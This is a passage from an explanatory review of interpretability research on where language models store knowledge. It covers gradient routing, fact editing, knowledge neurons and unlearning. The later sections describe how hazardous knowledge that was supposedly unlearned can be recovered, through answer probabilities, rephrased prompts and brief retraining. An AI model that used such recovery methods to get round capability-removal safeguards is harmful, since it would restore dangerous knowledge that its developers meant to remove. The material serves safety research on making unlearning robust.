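Researchers can also choose before training where a model will store a capability, using gradient routing, a method that Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. In ordinary training, each piece of text can change every weight a little. With gradient routing, researchers label some of the text by topic and let it change only the part of the model they have set aside for that topic. They can delete that part after training.

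Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes later work that used this idea to confine dangerous knowledge to some of a model's parameters, making it easy to remove after training. The method, *selective gradient masking*, did better than filtering dangerous text out of the training data, especially when the labels contained mistakes. Restoring the removed knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did after conventional unlearning.

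The advantage with imperfect labels may come from where models store what they learn. If a filter misses a chemistry document, the model can store the knowledge from it anywhere. But if one part of the model already specialises in chemistry, training on the missed document may mainly strengthen that part.

These models could serve as a positive test for masking studies. A researcher could give one to a colleague who doesn't know which part holds the skill, and see whether the colleague can find it with the usual search. A method that can't find a skill deliberately confined to one part is unlikely to find one in an ordinary model.

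guydar, in *Localization By Design via Semantic Dropout Masks*, points out some limits of gradient routing. Researchers have to choose the skills in advance. Text on one topic also still passes through the whole model, even though it changes only one part, so the parts can come to depend on each other. Strict separation could avoid this, but it might stop a model from using what it learns on one topic to improve on a related one.

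guydar's proposed solution is to let the meaning of each text determine which weights it uses and changes. Similar texts would share many weights and unrelated ones very few. If each text used one in 10,000 of the adjustable weights, two unrelated texts would have only about one in 100 million in common. A researcher could then find any skill later by checking which weights its examples had used. This is only a sketch, and guydar hasn't tested it.

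Gradient routing shows that a transformer can hold a skill in a part that researchers can remove. It is weak evidence about whether ordinary training produces such parts, because the researchers had to intervene to create them.

### Editing a fact away from where it seems to be

Hase and colleagues tested whether the layer where GPT-J appears to store a fact is the best layer to edit to change that fact. To locate a fact, they added noise to the words for its subject so that the model could no longer give the answer, then restored the normal activations one layer at a time. The layers that brought the answer back were the fact's apparent location. As the first section described, this location was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. They also tried variations on the editing task, and the location helped only slightly even when the task closely resembled the procedure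 for locating the fact.

The residual stream could explain this, because an edit to one layer can outweigh what another layer adds to it. Suppose layer 6 adds 5 to the logit for "Paris" when the prompt asks for the capital of France. If an edit makes layer 15 add 8 to the logit for "Rome" on the same prompt, the model will answer "Rome", even though the original fact is untouched and layer 6 still adds 5 to "Paris".

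Shone and Dunlap found that when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A vector that promotes "Rome" in layer 15 should therefore also promote it in many other layers. This would make editing easier, because an editor could insert the vector in any of those layers.

Hase and colleagues' result is strong evidence that a successful edit does not prove where a fact is stored, because an edit can work in a layer that never held the fact. Dai and others had used successful edits to support their claims about location.

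The poor match is weaker evidence against the idea that facts have locations at all, because it could be a failure of the search. Restoring activations shows where information about the subject is available during a run, which may not be where the relevant weights are. In LACUNA, deletion worked much better when the researchers knew which weights to change, which supports this explanation.

Overriding stored information is enough if the goal of an edit is to make the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris", but not if the goal is to delete a phone number.

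Chang and colleagues argue that masking is a better test of location than editing. An editor can adjust thousands of weights until the model gives the desired answer, but masking can only remove what the chosen neurons contribute, so it is harder to succeed with the wrong neurons. This is a fair point about editing, but masking can also succeed by cutting off access to a fact stored elsewhere.

### Whether knowledge neurons hold knowledge

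In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Jingcheng Niu and colleagues gave three main reasons to question whether the neurons that Dai and colleagues found hold facts in any meaningful sense.

The search used to find knowledge neurons also found neurons for grammar, including the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun. Changing those neurons affected the model's grammar much as changing knowledge neurons affects the facts it states. The search therefore seems to find neurons that favour certain words in certain contexts, whether or not those words express a fact.

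They also found that changing the neurons often shifted the probabilities without changing the model's preferred answer. If masking a neuron lowers the probability of "Paris" from 90% to 70%, the neuron has some influence on the answer, but the model can still produce it without that neuron.

Finally, Niu and colleagues tested whether edited models could use a new fact when it was worded differently. If an edit teaches a model that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada, and it should give the same answer when a question uses a synonym. Edited models often failed these tests. They concluded that feed-forward weights store complex patterns that don't amount to knowledge.

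The grammar result undermines the use of the search as evidence. If the method returns a short list of neurons for almost any choice between words, a short list for a fact is weak evidence about how the model stores facts in particular. The result doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere, since some neurons could store grammatical patterns and others factual ones.

The argument about reversed facts is more open to challenge. Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed in 2023 that even unedited models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". So if we expect an edited fact to work in both directions, we may be asking for more than the model can do with facts it learned normally. The synonym test is fairer, because a model that knows a fact can usually recognise it in slightly different words. Researchers could settle this by giving both tests to the unedited model,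 using facts it already knows, and comparing the results.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge". The storage claim requires only that a neuron's weights hold some of what makes the model answer "Paris" and not "Rome". A complex pattern could do that, and the neuron doesn't have to understand what a capital is. Shone and Dunlap's view that many neurons for related concepts each contribute to a fact is compatible with most of what Niu and colleagues found. It explains why changing a few neurons often isn't enough to change the answer. But it means a short list of neurons is only a small part of what the model uses to recall the fact.

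### What it means when a lost skill comes back

Unlearning methods retrain a model so that it no longer gives certain information, usually because the information is private or dangerous. If the model gives the information again after a small change, the method probably didn't remove it. As described earlier, Shone and Dunlap concluded in November 2026 that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

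Some of Shone and Dunlap's evidence required no retraining. In the usual test, a model picks one of four lettered options, and some of the unlearned models scored little better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that the models gave to the answers themselves. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had been able to answer before unlearning, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) similarly describes models that seemed to have forgotten information until researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

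Comparing probabilities adds no information to the model, and neither does comparing logits, as suggested earlier for masked models. Whatever makes the right answers more probable must therefore have survived the unlearning.

Retraining is harder to interpret because it adds information. Suppose a model can no longer produce 1,000 facts, and a researcher retrains it on those facts until it can. The model may have regained access to facts that were still in its weights, or it may have learned them again from the retraining text. Fast relearning doesn't show which happened, because a model that has lost the facts may relearn them quickly if its weights still encode the language, the subject and the kind of answer expected.

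Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger addressed this problem in 2024. They took models that had undergone unlearning, retrained them on some of the missing facts, and tested them on others that couldn't be worked out from the first set. According to the report by 凤凰网, the models' accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining didn't include the tested facts, so it must have restored access to facts that were still in the weights.

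Retraining works best as a test with facts that nobody could guess. If a model is retrained on some people's phone numbers and then recites someone else's ten-digit number, it almost certainly had that number already, since a random guess would be right once in 10 billion attempts. An email address is weaker evidence, because a model might guess it from the person's name.

If retraining brings back the tested facts, the information survived. If the facts don't come back, the information may still be there, because the researcher may not have retrained the model for long enough or in the right way.

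Deletion may also fail because it misses some of the places where a fact is stored. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suggest in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that existing methods leave out the embedding layer, which converts each token into the vector that enters the first layer. Masking feed-forward neurons does not change that layer either, so anything stored there survives.

Deleting the right weights may work better on facts that researchers plant late in training than on those a model learned at the start. In a summary on the website of MATS, a research training programme, Deeb and Roger warn that tests using facts from an extra round of training may make unlearning look more robust than it is. This is a reason for caution about INJ, which planted its sentences after ordinary training had ended. It may apply less to LACUNA, which mixed its data with general text, but those models also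 learned the data late.

Researchers could adapt Deeb and Roger's method to test the storage claim. Suppose masking 500 neurons lowers a model's accuracy on 1,000 unguessable facts from 90% to 10%. The researchers keep those neurons switched off and retrain the other weights on half of the facts. If accuracy on the other half rises to 80%, the masked neurons can't have held the only copy of most of those facts, since the model now recalls them without those neurons. The neurons probably helped the model retrieve or state the facts. If accuracy on the other half stays at 10%, the storage claim becomes more plausible, although the model could still need those neurons to retrieve facts stored elsewhere.

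This test doesn't work for a skill such as addition. A model that has never learned to add can learn from some sums and then solve others, so success on new sums doesn't show that the skill was there before retraining. The researcher needs to compare the masked model with one that never had the skill. If the masked model needs 200 training steps and the other needs 5,000, the masked model must have kept something useful. But what it kept could be the procedure for adding, or only the ability to recognise digits and keep them in order, which would also make addition faster to learn.

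The sevenfold difference for *selective gradient masking* also doesn't show how much of the skill the new method left in the model, only that conventional unlearning left more. A model trained from the start without the dangerous text would be a better comparison, because it would show how long the skill takes to learn when there is nothing to recover.
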